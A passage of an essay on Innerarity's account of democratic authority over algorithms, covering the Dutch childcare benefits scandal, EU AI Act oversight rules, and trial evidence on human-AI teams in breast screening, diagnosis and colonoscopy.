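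Several people and institutions were held accountable for the harm, but late and incompletely. A junior finance minister resigned in December 2019 and the whole government resigned in January 2021, though its prime minister, Mark Rutte, won the election two months later and stayed in office. The state promised each wronged parent at least 30,000 euros. Prosecutors opened no criminal investigation into the tax authority. The data protection authority fined the tax authority 2.75 million euros, which it paid to the state out of public money.

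Some of Innerarity's recommendations would probably have helped. An independent body examining the model before use would have had to ask why it included nationality. If each score had come with reasons, officials could have checked them and parents could have contested them. His division between goals and means would have helped less. Parliament had called for a hard line after an earlier fraud involving Bulgarian gangs, so the goal had democratic backing, and the cruel demand for full repayment came from how people interpreted the law.

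For years the Netherlands lacked the other half of Innerarity's principle, a way to reconsider the goal. It took persistent journalists and a few members of parliament to force that. Authorisation explains who may decide, but it doesn't protect a minority from what the majority authorises. That protection requires rights that no vote can remove. Innerarity invokes human rights in his report for UNESCO, but his argument about authorisation doesn't supply them.

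### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act now addresses the official's position. Under Article 14, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, stay alert to the risk of relying on it too much, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Another article requires the organisations that use such systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act's high-risk list includes systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim essential benefits, so the rules would cover a model like the Dutch one.

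When the Union adopted the Act in 2024, it scheduled Article 14 to apply to systems on that list from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to 2 December 2027 at the latest.

Article 14 fits Innerarity's view better than a simple demand for human approval would. It requires oversight in proportion to the risk, and for most uses it doesn't require a person to approve each result. A Dutch official working under it should have known what the score meant and had the power to ignore it. But the article concerns the oversight of a system whose purpose somebody has already chosen. An overseer may be able to reverse a wrong score but not to question whether the state should look for fraud this way. Other provisions of the Act address part of that question, such as its list of banned practices and the duty of public bodies to assess the effect on fundamental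 rights before they use a high-risk system. The rest is for parliaments to decide, as Innerarity would want.

### Who fixes the arrangement?

The most serious complaint against Innerarity's model is that it gives no procedure for assigning particular decisions. He says that citizens set the goals and algorithms serve them, but a ministry that wants to know whether software may reject a disability claim, or only recommend a rejection, will not find the answer in his texts. He acknowledges this in the introduction to the book, where he says that philosophers like him care less about how to regulate than about the legitimacy of the regulation, and that they do not provide solutions for transparency. That is a fair division of labour for a philosopher, but it leaves his proposal about who should do what incomplete.

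By the time a town council buys a system, the private firm supplying it has usually chosen the training data, the default settings and how much the council may see of how the system works. The council can accept or refuse the package, and it keeps its legal authority to decide, but the firm has already made many of the important decisions.

Innerarity wants political intervention throughout a system's life cycle, including before it is sold. In his report for UNESCO, he argues that independent oversight is effective only if it begins before problems arise. Large companies can quickly pay a fine of any size, and once a technology is in use, the damage is often hard or impossible to undo. He proposes audits of algorithms and ways for people to contest decisions, with public agencies, civil society organisations and company ethics committees overseeing the different phases. He also says societies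 may need to stop or reject some applications altogether.

This is a good answer to the problem of private power, at least in principle. An agency that can inspect a system before it is sold has more bargaining power than any town council has alone. The Dutch fine also supports his point about penalties, even though the offender was a public authority. His list of watchers is weaker. He doesn't say which of them could halt a system or what happens when they disagree, and a company's ethics committee works for the company it is meant to check. By the report's own account, today's democracies can manage the digital transformation only to a limited extent.

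One can still derive a rough test for particular decisions from his principles. Before delegating a decision, an authority should be able to say who set its goal, how an affected person can challenge the result, and how the authority would resume making the decision itself. The last requirement is probably the hardest to meet. A benefits office that has let its experienced caseworkers go may still have the legal right to switch off the software but have nobody left who can do the work.

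## Do people and machines together do better than either alone?

Innerarity's argument is conceptual and he runs no experiments, so evidence on how well people and machines perform together has to come from other researchers. His argument suggests that if people and machines are good at different things, a well-arranged pair should do better than either alone, which those researchers can measure.

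Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, use "human augmentation" for cases where a person and a machine together outperform the person alone. They use "human-AI synergy" for the higher standard, where the pair outperforms whichever of the two is stronger alone. Most people have synergy in mind when they praise teamwork between humans and AI, since without it one could simply use the stronger of the two.

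Synergy requires the two sides to make different errors, but different errors don't guarantee it. In an invented example, a doctor and a program each say whether 100 patients have a certain disease. The doctor gets 70 right and the program gets 80. Both get the same 55 right, and both get only 5 wrong. They disagree on the other 40, where the program is right 25 times and the doctor 15.

If the doctor sees the program's answers and always knows whether to believe them or her own, she gets 95 right. If she tosses a coin whenever they disagree, she can expect 75, which is more than her own 70 but fewer than the program's 80. Always deferring to the program would make her right in 25 of the 40 disagreements, so to beat it she has to choose correctly in more than 25. She therefore also needs to be able to recognise when the program is likely to be wrong.

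### The experiments up to 2023

Vaccaro and colleagues, writing in *Nature Human Behaviour*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment had measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. On average, the combinations did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two did better alone (both differences are Hedges' g).

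When participants chose among fixed options, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (−0.27). When participants created something, such as a text or an image, the combination did better (0.19), although with only 34 such results this gain could be due to chance. The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

Which side was stronger to begin with mattered more. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (0.46), and where the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (−0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a study that used the same set-up for several tasks. In classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was again right 73% of the time, people 55%, and the two together 69%. This is probably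 because people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the machine, though the experiments didn't test that directly.

These results are better evidence about the human in the loop than about cooperation as Innerarity understands it. In over 95% of the systems, a person received the AI's input and then made the final decision, and in most of the decision tasks the person and the AI had both worked on the whole problem. Only three experiments divided the work beforehand and gave the person and the AI separate parts. Their average effect was positive (0.22), but so uncertain that the true effect could easily be negative.

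The participants may also have had too little chance to learn. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) revisits the meta-analysis and argues that experimental designs have kept people from adapting how they work with AI. This argument is reasonable, because people who never find out which answers were right can't learn where the machine is weak. A clerk or doctor who works with it for years might learn this.

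### Doctors and language models

Most of those experiments used systems that are now old. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis by Sánchez (2026), describes a trial in which Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians six complex written cases. Half of the physicians could use the language model GPT-4 alongside their usual reference sources. They had a median score of 76%, against 74% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

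The doctors with access to GPT-4 gained almost nothing from it, although it was better at diagnosis than they were. The trial did not measure why, but they may have asked the wrong questions or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression. GPT-4 is far behind the models of late 2026, so the gap between model and doctor has probably widened, and more tasks now resemble the hotel reviews than the birds.

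Pooling many answers produced a more encouraging result. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of over 40,000 diagnoses that people and AI models made for more than 2,100 written cases. Mixed groups were more accurate than groups of only people or only models, because people and models made different errors, which tended to cancel out. This result meets the higher standard and supports Innerarity's view that human and algorithmic biases are different enough to correct each other.

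But pooling doctors' opinions works partly because no single doctor has to judge whom to believe. It makes good use of their knowledge without giving any of them the final say, so its success can't be an argument for human authority over decisions.

### A division of labour in breast screening

The Swedish MASAI trial tested a division of labour between radiologists and AI in breast cancer screening. In European screening programmes, two radiologists normally read every mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women either to this double reading or to screening with AI support.

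In the AI group, a commercial program called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, which were about 7% of the total. For scores of 8 and above, the program also marked suspicious spots, but radiologists were told to look at the images without the marks first. The program flagged the riskiest 1% or so of examinations, and radiologists were supposed to recall these women for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. Radiologists made the final decision in every case, sometimes in a consensus meeting of two.

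Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, report that screening found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the control group, or 6.4 and 5.0 per thousand women. False alarms were almost equal, at 772 and 765. Radiologists did 61,248 readings in the AI group, 44% fewer than the 109,692 in the control group.

Some cancers found by screening would never have caused harm, so a better test than the number found is the number of interval cancers, which come to light after a normal screening result and before the next round. In January 2026, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* that there were 1.55 interval cancers per thousand women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group. The difference may be due to chance, but the result ruled out a 20% increase, the limit the researchers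 had set. Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% without it, and correctly cleared the same share of healthy women.

The radiologists' final say made a large difference at the top of the scale. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (2023), an earlier analysis of the first 80,000 women, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues counted 490 examinations with the special flag. Radiologists recalled 189 of these women, and 136 turned out to have cancer. Recalling every flagged woman would have added 301 women to the 861 recalled in the AI group, and most of those additional recalls would probably have been unnecessary.

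The radiologists added very little at the bottom of the scale. They read 30,464 examinations with scores of 1 to 7, roughly two thirds of all the reading in the AI group, and found six cancers. Measured by cancers found per hour of work, this is a poor use of scarce specialists.

MASAI also involved a good deal of substitution, since the program replaced the second radiologist in nine out of ten examinations. This fits Innerarity's advice to think about tasks rather than jobs. The trial is a good example of his proposal because the researchers decided in advance who would do what. They matched human attention to the risk instead of asking a person to approve every examination in the same way.

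The trial shows that radiologists with AI do better than two radiologists without it, which is a strong version of the lower standard. It doesn't show whether this cooperation meets the higher standard, because no group had the AI decide alone and the program did not analyse the control group's images. The results also come from a single reading unit with mostly experienced radiologists, one AI product and one make of mammography machine, and the trial did not measure deaths. A larger trial has now begun at 30 sites in England, according to The Citizen's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

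*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares a newer version of the program with the one from MASAI. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had detected, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, the share stayed at about 45%. The update therefore made the program better at identifying cancers that radiologists already found, but not the ones they had missed.

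### When the advice is wrong

Sánchez also describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues on what happens when radiologists trust a system that makes mistakes. In it, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

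The researchers had made up the suggestions and included far more errors than a system in clinical use would make, and no patient's health was at stake. We can therefore infer little about ordinary screening from the size of the effect. The result does show that long experience protects people only partly. Missing advice can mislead them too. In a small study of ten British screening readers, the typical reader caught 71% of a set of cancers without AI, but only 39% with an AI system that had failed to flag them.

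In MASAI, Lång and colleagues used this influence on purpose, writing that they wanted "to take advantage of the bias introduced by AI". They expected a low score to make radiologists less prone to false alarms and a high one to make them more vigilant. This helps as long as the scores are usually right, and the overall results suggest that they were. The researchers also warn that people could come to rely too much on AI once they think of it as safe.

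Telling people about the danger of over-reliance may not be enough. In another trial that Sánchez reviews, 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI, and those who received advice with deliberate errors still reasoned less accurately. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may have helped somewhat. But the result is reason for caution about any law that, like the AI Act, expects overseers to stay alert to over-reliance.

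Sánchez suggests that the effort of checking explains much of the pattern, though nobody has tested this directly. A radiologist can inspect a marked spot in seconds, but a doctor checking a fluent argument for a rare diagnosis has to redo much of the diagnosis. If Sánchez is right, cooperation works best where verifying the machine's contribution takes a person much less effort than producing it herself, which isn't the case for many political decisions.

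### Do people lose the skill?

Innerarity says people can benefit from technologies that need a lot of data without giving up their ability to make decisions with little data. The closest clinical evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark possible growths on the screen during the exam.

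In a 2025 paper in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, which Sánchez summarises, Budzyń and colleagues studied doctors' unaided work before and after four Polish centres introduced such a system. They compared 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI in the three months before or after its introduction. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

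This was not a randomised trial, so the patients or something else may have differed between the two periods. If the loss was real, it happened quickly, and while the doctors were still performing some colonoscopies unaided, so occasional practice may not be enough to preserve a skill.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after it was taken away. The less experienced doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres in 31.9% of examinations before AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% afterwards. The experienced doctors' rate hardly changed, at 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2%. AI helped the less experienced doctors while they used it, but after adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers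 found no significant change in their unaided work.

Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI in other examinations when researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Any loss may therefore fade once doctors stop using AI. But a hospital that adopts AI normally keeps it, so when the system fails, its doctors will be in the same position as the Polish doctors. The Norwegian trial was also too small to exclude a moderate loss. Some of the less experienced doctors performed very few examinations in the last phase, and the trial counted polyps by size instead of confirming adenomas in a laboratory.

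These findings neither confirm nor refute Innerarity's claim. Spotting a growth on a screen takes perception and attention, whereas he was writing about judgement in unclear situations. None of these studies tested whether ministers or caseworkers who rely on AI get worse at such judgement. The Polish result is a reason to measure this and to stop assuming that they will keep the skill.

### When the machine does best alone

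In the hotel-review experiment, people given the final say got four fewer answers right in every hundred than the AI did alone. In the diagnostic trial, GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors who could consult it. Where a machine alone does better than any combination yet found, performance is a reason to take the person out of the task. Anyone who still wants a human to decide has to argue from accountability or legitimacy, and should say how many additional errors they would accept for it.

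Such cases need careful measurement, because a system can look better than it is. Sánchez recounts that hundreds of American hospitals used a program to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had independently evaluated it. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, it had missed two thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors who saw one alert at a time could not have noticed these error rates. People can improve a system's performance by comparing its output with what later happened to the patients, without having to approve each result.

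Accountability is a different reason for keeping a person involved. Lång and colleagues defend leaving the final decision to the radiologist partly because this reduces false alarms and partly because the law on AI reading scans alone is uncertain. The legal reason would remain even if radiologists no longer reduced false alarms. But it only justifies having somebody answer for the result, and that could be the head of a screening programme who chose the system and monitors it.

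Innerarity's argument from legitimacy doesn't require a person to read each scan either. A health service could let the program clear every scan with a score of 1 to 7, and MASAI suggests that this might miss up to six cancers in about 30,000 women. Someone would have to decide whether saving radiologists' time is worth that risk. On his account, that decision is political even if no person looks at the scans.
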